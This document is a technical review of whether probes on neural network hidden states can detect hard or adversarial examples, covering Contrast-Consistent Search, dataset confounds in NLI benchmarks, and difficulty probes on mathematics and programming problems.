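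$$s(A, B) = 1 - \frac{1}{|A|}\min_{H \supseteq A}\lvert B \cap H\rvert.$$

If there are 100 hard and 100 easy examples, and the fewest easy ones in any half-space containing all the hard ones is 20, the value is 0.8. The value is 1 exactly when the groups are strictly separable, and it can be negative if $B$ is larger than $A$. Swapping the groups usually changes the result. For example, the easy examples might form a compact cluster that a half-space can contain with few hard ones, while the hard ones are scattered on all sides of it.

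Wei and colleagues prove that applying a linear map to the points, with or without a shift, does not change the value as long as the map loses none of their dimensions. Rotating or stretching a layer's points therefore has no effect, and any improvement must come from a nonlinear step. Ridge-regularised logistic regression lacks this property because stretching a coordinate changes how strongly the penalty affects it.

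Because the half-space must contain all of $A$, the measure is sensitive to outliers. One mislabelled example can force the half-space to include a large part of $B$, and SNLI contains mislabelled examples. Small samples are also a problem, because by Cover's theorem points in general position always score 1 when there are fewer examples than dimensions. The exact value is hard to compute for real networks, so Wei and colleagues use a search that can only underestimate it. Their experiments used constructed data and Vision Transformers, which classify images.

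### Contrast-Consistent Search

All the methods so far need labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which searches the hidden states for the answers to yes-or-no questions without using labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

Each question $q_i$ becomes a contrast pair of texts. If the question is whether "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", then $x_i^+$ is the question followed by "Yes" and $x_i^-$ is the question followed by "No". The network processes both texts and produces a hidden state for each. The two states differ in whether the answer is true, but also in the final word, which is much easier to detect. To remove the effect of the final word, Burns and colleagues subtract the mean of all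 "Yes" states from each "Yes" state, and do the same for "No". A linear probe with a sigmoid function then maps each state to the probability that its answer is true, $p_i^+$ or $p_i^-$.

Training minimises the average over all pairs of

$$\left[p_i^+ - (1 - p_i^-)\right]^2 + \min\left(p_i^+, p_i^-\right)^2.$$

The first part, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, so assigning 0.5 to every text would minimize it. The second part, the confidence loss, penalizes this because it is low only when at least one of the two probabilities is small. Assigning 0 to both texts would minimize the confidence loss, but the consistency loss penalizes that. A pair with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while a pair with 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. To answer a question, the method averages $p_i^+$ and $1 - p_i^-$ and checks whether the result exceeds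 0.5.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, two of them for NLI. Across five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one answer. They also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. These results used the last layer, but in further tests middle layers sometimes worked better.

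CCS can miss answers that a probe trained with labels would find, so a low CCS score at a layer does not mean that a label probe would fail there. Logistic regression trained with labels on the same hidden states reached 83.7% accuracy on average. The CCS losses also don't determine which side of the probe means "yes", because they stay the same when all the answers are swapped. Burns and colleagues evaluated both readings and kept the more accurate one, so the reported accuracy cannot fall below 50%. Applying CCS to three-way NLI also requires turning the task into a yes-or-no question, for instance by merging neutral and contradiction.

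The larger problem for difficult examples is that CCS may find a direction that doesn't represent truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), drawing on a critique from the year before, points out that once the "Yes"/"No" difference is removed, the next most prominent feature may not be the knowledge the probe is meant to find. It could be the overlap shortcut instead. A probe that calls "Yes" true whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis, and "No" true otherwise, is perfectly consistent and confident, so both losses are zero. It would also usually be right on ordinary NLI examples, and only shortcut-breaking examples could reveal that it tracks overlap rather than entailment.

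## At which layer can adversarial examples be told apart from ordinary ones?

The most direct test is to train a membership probe at every layer of an NLI model to tell ANLI or HANS examples from MNLI examples, and see where its accuracy rises. A short literature search found no study that does this, though it may have missed one. The experiment would be easy to run but hard to interpret, because the datasets differ in length, topic, vocabulary and style, and a probe can reach a high score using any of these differences.

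### Attacked texts in sentiment and topic classifiers

The closest layer-by-layer study concerns other tasks. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification*, used BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of film reviews (from the datasets IMDB or SST-2) or the topic of news stories (AG-News). They gave each model three kinds of text:

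- new texts from the dataset on which the model had been trained
- texts from other datasets, including restaurant reviews from Yelp
- attacked texts, in which a program had replaced words with synonyms until the model's answer changed

The attacked texts are adversarial in a different sense from ANLI's examples, which people wrote to be difficult. Each attacked text is an ordinary review or news story with fewer than a quarter of its words changed.

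Chiang and Lee did not train a membership probe. At each of the 12 layers, they took 4,000 training texts per class and computed the mean hidden state $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes. They then scored each new text by how close its hidden state $h$ lies to the nearest class mean:

$$S(h) = \max_c\left[-\tfrac{1}{2}(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)\right] + \text{constant}.$$

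A low score means the text is unlike the training texts at that layer. The method is not trained on examples of the unusual group, so unlike a trained probe, it cannot learn whatever feature happens to distinguish them. The researchers measured how well the score separates the groups by computing the AUROC on up to 500 texts of each kind.

Texts from other datasets stood out from layer 1. Attacked texts looked ordinary through most of the network, and for most attacks the AUROC rose abruptly at layer 10. Chiang and Lee found this pattern in every combination of dataset and attack they tried. It appeared with both the CLS vector and the average over tokens, but more clearly with the CLS vector.

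The differences between datasets sometimes faded in later layers. In a model trained on IMDB, the representations of SST-2 and Yelp reviews became more like those of IMDB reviews, while those of news stories stayed distinct. This may be because the model had learned to sort reviews by sentiment, which depends little on a review's length or whether it is about a film or a restaurant.

ANLI and HANS contain many examples that models get wrong, like the attacked texts, but they are also different datasets from MNLI, like the other unusual group. If NLI models behave like these classifiers, a probe would separate ANLI and HANS from MNLI at layer 1 because they are different datasets, and its high score there would leave little room to see an effect of difficulty in later layers.

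The abrupt rise at layer 10 may not carry over to NLI either. An attack stops as soon as the model's answer changes, so the attacked text tends to end up near the boundary between two answers. Chiang and Lee found that models were less confident on attacked texts, and that the probability of the top answer was an excellent detector of them. The late layers may therefore separate attacked texts simply because those layers reflect the model's uncertainty about its answer. On ANLI, however, DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, was usually confident in a wrong answer. Williams and colleagues found that it gave the correct label an average probability of only 0.21 to 0.25, depending on the type of reasoning, while the average entropy of its predictions was 0.33 to 0.37 bits out of a possible 1.58.

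### HANS and MNLI in pretrained BERT

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Delbari and Pilehvar (2025) plotted the CLS vectors of MNLI and HANS examples from pretrained BERT, before any training on NLI, and found that the two datasets occupy different regions. They suggest this could explain why models trained on MNLI fail on HANS. Fine-tuning arranges the region that MNLI occupies but doesn't penalize errors elsewhere, because the training data has no examples there.

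The plot has no separation score and does not compare layers. The pattern it shows may also be unrelated to difficulty. Pretrained BERT has not learned to assign NLI labels, so errors on the HANS examples cannot be what sets them apart. HANS also varies in difficulty. After training on MNLI, BERT does well on the entailment half and fails on the other half, even though both come from the same generator.

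A simpler explanation is that the texts themselves differ. HANS repeats a small vocabulary in a limited set of sentence patterns, whereas MNLI is varied writing by many people. A model trained to predict missing words is likely to represent these texts differently, whatever their labels.

Training a probe to distinguish SNLI from MNLI, two ordinary datasets, would show how well it can separate datasets by style alone. If it separates SNLI from MNLI as well as it separates HANS from MNLI, and at the same layers, its success on HANS is no evidence that the network represents difficulty.

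### How much length alone can explain

For ANLI, one can estimate how well a probe would do if it used nothing but length. Williams and colleagues report that ANLI premises have 55.6 words on average, with a standard deviation of 13.7, and MNLI premises 19.5 words, with a standard deviation of 13.6. Suppose one calls every example with a premise longer than the midpoint, 37.55 words, adversarial. If lengths follow a normal distribution and the two groups are equally large, the share of correct decisions is

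$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{55.6-37.55}{13.7}\right)+\Phi\!\left(\frac{37.55-19.5}{13.6}\right)\right] \approx \frac{0.906+0.908}{2} \approx 0.91,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This calculation and the percentages below do not appear in the paper, which gives only the lengths.

| ANLI examples compared with MNLI | Mean premise length (standard deviation) | Correct by length alone |
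|---|---|---|
| All rounds | 55.6 (13.7) | 91% |
| Round 1 | 54.1 (8.35) | 94% |
| Round 2 | 54.2 (8.24) | 94% |
| Round 3 | 59.2 (21.5) | 87% |

These figures are rough. A normal distribution with MNLI's mean and standard deviation would give almost 8% of premises a negative length, so the real distribution must be skewed. Still, 90% accuracy at telling ANLI from MNLI would not show that a probe uses anything beyond length. Round 3 is the hardest for models, but its lengths vary more, so length separates it from MNLI less well than it separates rounds 1 and 2. A researcher who saw membership accuracy fall from round 1 to round 3 might therefore conclude that the network represents the hardest examples less distinctly, even if the spread in lengths were the only cause.

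A probe on the average of the token vectors could pick up input length even before the first layer, because BERT adds a position vector to each token's vector. The CLS vector can reflect length only after the first layer.

Cutting all premises to 20 words would remove the difference in length, but it would also remove information that the label depends on. It is better to select ANLI and MNLI examples with premises of similar length. Hypothesis length is less of a problem, as the average is 10.3 words in ANLI and 10.4 in MNLI. Even with lengths matched, the datasets differ in topic. The premises in ANLI's first round come from the opening lines of Wikipedia articles. In the premises of that round's 1,000 development examples, Williams and colleagues counted "film" 299 times and "(born" 169 times. A probe could do well by recognising the start of an encyclopedia article.

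The Stress Tests are even easier to recognise. The word-overlap test adds "and true is true" to the end of each hypothesis, and the negation test adds "and false is not true". The length test adds "and true is true" five times to the end of the premise. A text search for these phrases would identify the altered examples almost perfectly, without a neural network. It would work equally well when the added phrase lowers a model's accuracy only slightly. In Delbari and Pilehvar's experiments, a BERT model that scored about 84% on ordinary MNLI examples scored 82% on the length test and 56% on the negation test.

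### A perfect probe that may have found only the dataset

Matching examples on length or topic would not help if the property of interest and the dataset always go together. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, demonstrated the problem with three kinds of reasoning: deduction, induction and abduction, which means inferring the best explanation. They used Qwen3-14B, a language model with 40 layers and hidden states of 5,120 numbers. Each kind of reasoning had its own source of 250 questions:

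- Deduction: logic problems with four options, from LogiQA 2.0.
- Induction: science questions with four options, from ARC-Challenge.
- Abduction: questions from αNLI, which give two observations and ask which of two hypotheses best explains them. Despite its name, this dataset does not use the three NLI labels.

They trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the kind of reasoning from the hidden state of the last input token. With five-fold cross-validation, accuracy was near chance in the early layers and rose steadily to 100% at layer 32. At that layer, the three groups also formed distinct clusters, with less than 1.5% overlap. These results might suggest that the network identifies the kind of reasoning about four fifths of the way through.

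But a probe trained to predict the source dataset also reached 100% at layer 32. Every deductive question came from LogiQA, every inductive one from ARC and every abductive one from αNLI, so the two probes had the same labels under different names. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect when Sahoo and colleagues kept only the two datasets with four options, so the number of options was not the only cue. They also report that a classifier given only the number of options scored 33.3%. This is puzzling, because answering "abduction" whenever there are two options and "deduction" whenever there are four would be right on two thirds of the questions.

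All the prompts end with the same words, so a probe on the last token must start at chance, as one on BERT's CLS token does. Its low accuracy in early layers therefore does not show that the network was slow to register the format. A probe on the average of all tokens would probably separate the datasets at an earlier layer. In Chiang and Lee's classifiers, other datasets could be told apart from layer 1 onward. The layer at which a difference between datasets appears thus depends on the model, the method and the vector researchers choose, and the same must be true of ANLI and MNLI.

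#### The residual test

Sahoo and colleagues then tried to remove the effect of format by fitting a regression that predicts the hidden states at layer 32 from the source dataset, the number of options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the predictions from the hidden states and retrained the probe on the residuals. Its accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%, and they concluded that format explains the entire separation.

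The test cannot support this conclusion, because the source dataset was one of the features. With the source as input, the regression can predict the mean hidden state of each dataset, and subtracting it leaves all three groups with a mean close to zero. If $r_i$ are the residuals and the groups are equally large, the gradient of the probe's loss for group $k$, starting from zero weights, is

$$\left.\nabla_{W_k}\mathcal{L}\right|_{W=0} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\mathbf{1}[y_i=k]-\tfrac{1}{3}\right)r_i = -\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\bar r_k-\bar r\right),$$

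where $\bar r_k$ is the mean of group $k$ and $\bar r$ the mean of all residuals. This is zero when the groups have the same mean. Because the loss is convex, zero weights are then the best solution, and the probe can only guess.

The same would happen if the network did represent the three kinds of reasoning, because the subtraction would remove that difference too. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and suggest repeating the test with only the number of options and the response length, but leave this for future work. Their experiment shows that perfect accuracy is no evidence for a representation of reasoning when each kind of reasoning has its own dataset, though it doesn't rule out such a representation.

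#### The causal test

They also tested whether the separation affects what the model does. They took the difference between the mean hidden states of two groups and added it at layer 32 while the model answered up to 15 questions it had previously got wrong. The model got 40.0% of them right, compared with an average of 31.7% when they added random vectors of the same size. Five of the 20 random vectors did at least as well as the difference vector, which gives a p-value of (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286.

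This is weak evidence in either direction. With 15 questions, the difference between 40.0% and 31.7% is little more than one question. With 20 random directions, the p-value cannot fall below 1/21, or 0.048, so only a direction that beat all 20 would have counted as significant. In another comparison, the model's written reasoning resembled a description of the intended kind of reasoning 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. Sahoo and colleagues take this to mean the model uses largely the same strategy for all three, though they note the result depends on how they worded the descriptions.

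Lee and Park (2026), in *Market Signal Injection*, found a similar gap between how well probes separate inputs and how much those inputs change behaviour in language models that set prices. Linear probes distinguished manipulated from normal market information with an AUROC of 1.00 in all eleven comparisons, but the effect on an index of firms' profits ranged from 0.156 to 3.687.

A probe trained to distinguish ANLI examples from MNLI examples would have the same flaw as the probe for kinds of reasoning. Every adversarial example would come from ANLI and every ordinary example from MNLI, so no analysis of the probe's accuracy could determine whether it was detecting difficulty or the source dataset.

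### A design that could answer the question

A better experiment would take both groups from the same source. ANLI may contain suitable examples, because its training set includes both successful and failed attempts to fool the model. Where the data records the model's answers, researchers could compare a hypothesis that fooled the model with one that did not, using pairs that share a premise and a label. This would remove differences in premise length and topic between the groups.

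HANS is less suitable because a membership probe on it is also a label probe. Adding easy non-entailments generated from the same vocabulary, such as "The judge was paid by the actor" paired with "The doctor danced", would separate membership from label. But only the hard non-entailments would have full word overlap, so a probe could succeed by detecting overlap.

The hypotheses in the ANLI comparison would still need matching, because a worker whose first attempt failed may have tried a longer sentence, a number or a double negation. For each hypothesis that fooled the model, researchers could select one that did not, with about the same length, the same share of words from the premise and the same number of negations. They cannot match vocabulary exactly in freely written text, but they can train a simple classifier on word counts to check for remaining differences. If it can tell the groups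 apart, they need closer matches or must account for the difference when interpreting the probe.

The test examples should also differ from the training examples in more than wording. All hypotheses about the same passage should go into the same set, either training or test, so that the probe cannot rely on facts about one passage. Ideally, the same would apply to hypotheses by the same worker, because some workers may have reused a favourite trick. With generated sentences, some templates should be left out of training entirely. A probe trained on passives and relative clauses, for example, could be tested on conjunctions.

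Every layer's score then needs comparison with a text-only baseline. This is a classifier that sees measurable features $f$ of the text, such as length, overlap, negations and word counts, but no hidden states. Nie and colleagues used a related baseline for labels when they trained a model on hypotheses alone. For membership, one can train a classifier on the features and another on the features together with the hidden state $h^{(\ell)}$, and take the difference:

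$$\Delta_\ell = \mathrm{AUROC}\left(f, h^{(\ell)}\right) - \mathrm{AUROC}(f).$$

Suppose the listed features alone reach 0.70, and adding the hidden state raises this to 0.71 at layer 2 and 0.82 at layer 9. The features would then not capture the difference between hard and easy examples that becomes readable between those layers.

The probe could still be detecting a property of the text that nobody thought to list. A hidden state contains no information about an example beyond what is in the text, so a sufficiently powerful text classifier could in principle match any probe. Running the same examples through a second network that finds them easier would therefore help. Round 1 of ANLI allows this comparison. On its development set, Williams and colleagues found that the BERT model used to collect the examples gave the correct label an average probability of 0.10 to 0.13, depending on the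 type of reasoning. The RoBERTa model from round 2, which had trained on round 1 data, gave the correct label 0.60 to 0.69. If hypotheses that fooled BERT are equally separable in both networks, the probe has probably found a feature of the text. If they are separable only in BERT, the probe is more likely to be detecting BERT's own difficulty with them, although the two networks also differ in their training.

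Researchers who use regression to remove the effects of format, as Sahoo and colleagues did, should include measured features such as length but leave out the group label and anything that determines it. They should fit the regression only on the training examples. A causal test would need far more than 15 questions, and at least 99 random directions to make a p-value of 0.01 possible.

All of this requires both successful and failed attempts to fool the same model. Another way to keep the source fixed is to score the difficulty of each example in a single ordinary dataset.

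## Can a probe tell hard examples from easy ones within a single dataset?

In *A Simple Hash-Based Early Exiting Approach For Language Understanding and Generation*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested whether a network can learn to predict how difficult an SNLI example is, and found that it mostly could not. They tested difficulty for people and for a model separately.

To test difficulty for people, they used 1,119 SNLI pairs on which the annotators had reached no majority as the hard group. The easy group was 1,119 labelled pairs, split equally between the three labels. They then fine-tuned BERT on 1,238 of these pairs to predict the group. BERT fitted the training pairs well but got only about 60% of the remaining 1,000 right, where guessing gives 50%. The standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so BERT did learn a little about how the groups differ.

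To measure difficulty for a model, Sun and colleagues trained a BERT-base with a classifier after each of its 12 layers and recorded which classifiers answered correctly on each of SNLI's 9,842 development pairs. They then trained a second network to predict these 12 outcomes from the text, using 8,000 pairs for training and 1,842 for testing. Because most outcomes were correct answers, they also measured how well each method found the errors, using the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted errors that were real with the share of real errors found. Always predicting the more common outcome at each layer scored 45.7, three simpler classifiers scored between 47.6 and 49.4, and BERT scored 54.9. Only BERT had higher accuracy than always predicting the more common outcome, and the difference was slight.

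The majority rule identifies 36.7% of the errors without using any information about individual examples. It can do so only by predicting an error for every pair at some layers, presumably the earliest, where most answers are wrong. Part of each method's score may therefore come from predicting which layers are inaccurate rather than which examples are hard.

Neither experiment shows where in the network difficulty becomes readable, because Sun and colleagues trained all of BERT rather than a separate probe for each layer. One of their simpler classifiers comes close to a probe, since it is linear and predicts from the hidden state at each layer whether the answer there is correct. It scored 48.8, but this is a single figure for all layers. Sun and colleagues also warn that other models or training methods might succeed where theirs failed.

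### Difficulty probes on mathematics and programming problems

Probes on larger language models have done much better, though on other tasks. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, probed 60 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on three sets of problems. The AMC problems, from a mathematics competition for school students, and the Codeforces problems, from programming contests, have difficulty scores based on human results. The scores for GSM8K, a set of elementary-school word problems, are based on the results of other language models.

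The AMC and GSM8K scores use item response theory, which Lalor and colleagues had applied to SNLI. In its simplest version, a solver with ability $\theta$ answers a problem of difficulty $b$ correctly with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}.$$

A solver whose ability equals a problem's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is a unit higher succeeds 73% of the time. Fitting the formula to many solvers' answers gives each problem a difficulty that accounts for who attempted it.

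Lugoloobi and Russell sampled 500 problems from each set and recorded the hidden states at every layer for each of the fixed tokens that follow the problem text. At these tokens, the model has read the whole problem but has not begun to answer. They fitted a linear probe for each combination of layer and token and measured Spearman's rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty on held-out problems. This correlation is 1 if the two orderings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

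| Problems | Source of difficulty scores | Model | Best layer | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | people | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 38 of 80 | 0.88 |
| AMC | people | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61 of 80 | 0.88 |
| AMC | people | Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 74 of 80 | 0.88 |
| Codeforces | people | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 42 of 80 | 0.81 |
| GSM8K | language models | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 35 of 80 | 0.58 |

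They conclude that middle layers at the last token work best. This fits the Llama models, but the best layers of the two Qwen models are much later. They also chose the best layer and token from hundreds of combinations using the same scores they report, so the correlations are probably a little too high and the exact layer is uncertain.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, avoided this problem. They trained probes on 640 AMC problems, used 160 others to choose the layer and token, and tested the chosen probe once on 2,975 more. Its predictions still correlated with human difficulty at 0.83 to 0.87 in two Qwen2.5-Math models and in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with adjustable reasoning effort. The best layer for predicting whether the model itself would solve a problem was 22 of 28 in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 12, 13 or 16 of 24 in GPT-OSS-20B, depending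 on the reasoning effort.

*Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yin and colleagues, 2025) probed only the last layer at the last input token. It used DeepMath problems with difficulty levels from 3 to 9, which the paper describes as human annotations. The probe's predictions correlated with these levels at 0.82 to 0.87 in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The paper also states that difficulty emerges mainly in deep layers, but its test cannot show this because it applies a probe trained on the last layer to the attention outputs of earlier layers. That probe would miss difficulty that the earlier layers represent along a different direction.

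### How much the words alone reveal

The 2026 study tested how well difficulty can be predicted from the text alone, which Lugoloobi and Russell do not report. It used a linear model on word counts, with rarer words given more weight (TF-IDF). On the AMC problems, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.72 to 0.74 with human difficulty, compared with 0.15 for the number of words. The hidden states improve on this, but word counts alone already get much of the ordering right. For example, a problem that mentions logarithms is unlikely to be among the easiest.

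Lee and colleagues tested how much of their probe's success remained after controlling for prompt length, topic and the entropy of the model's first output token.

| Model | Correlation with difficulty | After the three controls |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.82 | 0.29 |

They emphasise that all three correlations stay positive, but for Qwen almost nothing is left. Topic is probably the main reason. If $p$ is the probe's prediction, $y$ the difficulty and $e$ the entropy, the correlation between $p$ and $y$ with entropy held fixed is

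$$r_{py \cdot e} = \frac{r_{py} - r_{pe}\,r_{ye}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{pe}^2)(1 - r_{ye}^2)}}.$$

For Qwen, the paper reports $r_{py} = 0.846$ and $r_{ye} = 0.599$. It does not report $r_{pe}$, but it gives entropy's correlation with difficulty as 0.372 when the probe is held fixed, which implies $r_{pe} \approx 0.506$. The formula then gives 0.79 for the probe's correlation with difficulty when entropy is held fixed, so controlling for entropy alone would have barely lowered the correlation from 0.846. Length hardly correlates with difficulty in this model (0.002).

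Controlling for topic may also remove real difficulty, since some topics are harder than others. The probe also detects more than broad subject areas. Lee and colleagues applied it without retraining to 500 problems from MATH, a set with five difficulty levels. For Qwen, the correlation was 0.47 overall and averaged 0.49 within each of the seven subjects. If the probe detected only the subject, the within-subject average would be close to zero. A probe that Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues trained on GSM8K also transferred to MATH. It predicted Qwen2.5-Math-7B's successes there with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.85 for a probe trained on MATH.

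Other studies from 2026 found that probes improved less on predictions made from the text. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe that predicted correct answers was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline built from the prompt. Within individual question categories, the differences were +3.0 and −2.5 points, which is consistent with no gain. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that, across different questions, features of the question predicted correctness about as well as hidden states did, but hidden states still carried a signal when comparing two answers to the same question. Useful text features can also go beyond surface properties. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) predicts difficulty well on GSM8K from descriptions such as whether the solver must set up an equation.

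### Human difficulty and model difficulty

Lugoloobi and Russell concluded that models represent human difficulty better than difficulty for language models, because the correlation was 0.88 on AMC and only 0.58 on GSM8K. But the two datasets contain different problems, and GSM8K's elementary-school arithmetic probably covers a narrower range of difficulty than AMC's competition problems.

The 2026 study compares both kinds on the same AMC problems. It defines difficulty for a model by the share of sampled answers that are correct, using 50 samples per problem for the Qwen models and 5 for GPT-OSS-20B. The probes predicted this less well than human difficulty, with a correlation of 0.64 in both Qwen2.5-Math models. In GPT-OSS-20B the correlation also fell as reasoning effort increased:

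| Reasoning effort | AMC problems solved | Human difficulty, probe | Model difficulty, probe | Model difficulty, TF-IDF | Model difficulty, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60.3% | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Medium | 77.8% | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| High | 83.7% | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

Human and model difficulty differ because students and models fail for different reasons. With more reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B solves many problems that students find hard, so its remaining failures are less related to what students find hard. The correlation between human difficulty and the difficulty predicted by the model-difficulty probe fell from about 0.65 at low reasoning effort to about 0.45 at high effort. At every effort level, the probe predicted the model's failures better than the human scores did. The model also wrote longer reasoning on problems that are hard for people,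 even when the model could solve them.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues interpret the falling scores as a sign that success becomes harder to read from the hidden states. A simpler explanation is that success becomes harder to predict from anything. The scores for word counts and length fell proportionally at least as much as the probe's, although the text had not changed. With only five samples per problem and 84% of problems solved, many problems must also share the same perfect score, leaving few differences to rank.

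A similar problem affects their headline result. When they probed for whether the majority of five answers would be correct, the average AUROC on three mathematics sets fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort. The AUROC did not fall on MATH, which has 5,000 test problems (0.848 at low effort and 0.855 at high effort). Most of the drop comes from the 30 problems of AIME 2025, another competition, where the AUROC fell from 0.731 to 0.375. The model solved 28 of the 30 at high effort, so the 0.375 depends on how the probe ranked two failures. The fall on AMC, from 0.793 to 0.691, is better evidence because it is based on almost 3,000 problems.

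How training affects the representation of human and model difficulty is also uncertain. Lugoloobi and Russell used reinforcement learning to raise Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 64.7% to 76.2%, and probed the model after every training step. The AMC probes stayed stable or improved, while the correlation for GSM8K probes in early and middle layers fell by up to half. The main model's results come from a single training run, and the two kinds of difficulty again came from different problems.

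In NLI too, the examples that are hard for networks can differ from those that are hard for people. *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns* (2019) estimated the difficulty of SNLI pairs from the answers of many networks. The easiest pair for one type of network, a contradiction whose premise is "Two dogs playing in snow", was among the hardest for people. *Predicting Human Psychometric Properties Using Computational Language Models* (2022) still found a correlation of 0.61 between human and transformer difficulty on items about quantifiers, though the correlation varied between categories.

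### Attempts to change a model's difficulty signal

A probe might predict difficulty well from information that the model never uses. To test this, Lugoloobi and Russell steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to its hidden states. Steering towards "easy" raised accuracy on MATH problems in every difficulty group, shortened the answers and made the model write more code. Steering towards "hard" mostly lowered accuracy.

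The effect may have little to do with difficulty. In one of their examples, the unsteered model repeated a single word until it reached the length limit, and steering made it produce a proper solution. Steering in any direction that stops such repetition would raise accuracy. They report no comparison with random directions, and note that the effect may be specific to this model.

Lee and colleagues selected individual attention heads (the parallel units that make up a layer's attention) whose output pointed towards "easy" or "hard" along the probe's direction, then amplified one group and weakened the other. The probe's estimate moved as intended, but this was almost guaranteed, because they had used the same probe to select the heads.

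They repeated the test with a separately trained probe and new problems. In Qwen2.5-7B, changing the selected heads to lower the estimated difficulty reduced it by 0.135, while changing random heads reduced it by 0.370. The selected heads had a larger effect than random ones in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (a fall of 0.653, compared with 0.073) and in Llama (a fall of 0.273, compared with a rise of 0.010). But when the change was meant to raise the estimated difficulty, heads matched only for activation size had a larger effect than the selected heads in the DeepSeek model, and the selected heads had almost no effect in Llama. The changes also affected the length of the models' answers, sometimes in opposite directions.

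Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues used the probes to choose which of several models should answer each problem, and did no steering. On MATH, this matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at high effort for about 70% lower cost. The probe's predictions are therefore useful to an outside system, whether or not the model itself uses the same information.

### Why difficulty seems harder to detect in SNLI

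An accuracy of 60% on SNLI and a correlation of 0.85 on AMC are hard to compare directly. A rough conversion assumes that predicted and actual difficulty follow a joint normal distribution and splits both at their medians. With a correlation of $r$, the two splits then agree on a share of examples equal to

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

A correlation of 0.85 corresponds to about 82% accuracy, and a correlation of about 0.31 to 60% accuracy. Expressed as a correlation, the SNLI result is far below the AMC results for human difficulty, but not much below the 0.40 for model difficulty in GPT-OSS-20B at high effort.

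**Noisy labels.** SNLI's difficulty labels depend on five votes. If shares $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ of all people would choose each label, the probability that five votes give no majority is

$$30\,p_1 p_2 p_3\,(p_1 p_2 + p_1 p_3 + p_2 p_3).$$

Even for a pair that splits people evenly between the three labels, this is only 37%. For a pair on which 70% of people choose one label, 20% another and 10% the third, it is still about 10%. If there were ten of these clearer pairs for every evenly split one, they would make up more than 70% of the hard pairs in the combined set. Chance may therefore have determined much of what Sun and colleagues tried to predict with BERT. AMC scores draw on the results of many students, so they should be much more reliable.

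**Narrow range.** Correlations shrink when all examples are similarly difficult. If selection reduces the standard deviation of difficulty to a fraction $u$ of its original value, a correlation of $r$ becomes

$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}.$$

With $u = 0.3$, a correlation of 0.85 falls to 0.44. This drop could explain the weak results for model difficulty on SNLI, where most answers were correct. It explains the 60% result less well, because that experiment deliberately compared pairs with and without a majority.

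**Smaller models.** BERT-base has about 110 million parameters, but size alone is unlikely to be decisive. The weakest of Lugoloobi and Russell's 60 models on AMC, with 0.5 billion parameters, still reached 0.82. They fitted the distance from a perfect correlation as

$$1 - \rho = C N^{-\alpha},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $\alpha = 0.045$ for AMC. Ten times as many parameters reduce the distance by only about 10%. Extending the trend down to BERT's size would lower 0.82 to about 0.81. Newer models have also seen far more text, however, and this may matter more than size. Zhang, Duan and colleagues, in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, found that recent models encode linearly whether a question is ambiguous, sometimes in a single neuron. Ambiguity is one reason annotators disagree about NLI pairs, so a probe on such a model might do better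 than BERT did.

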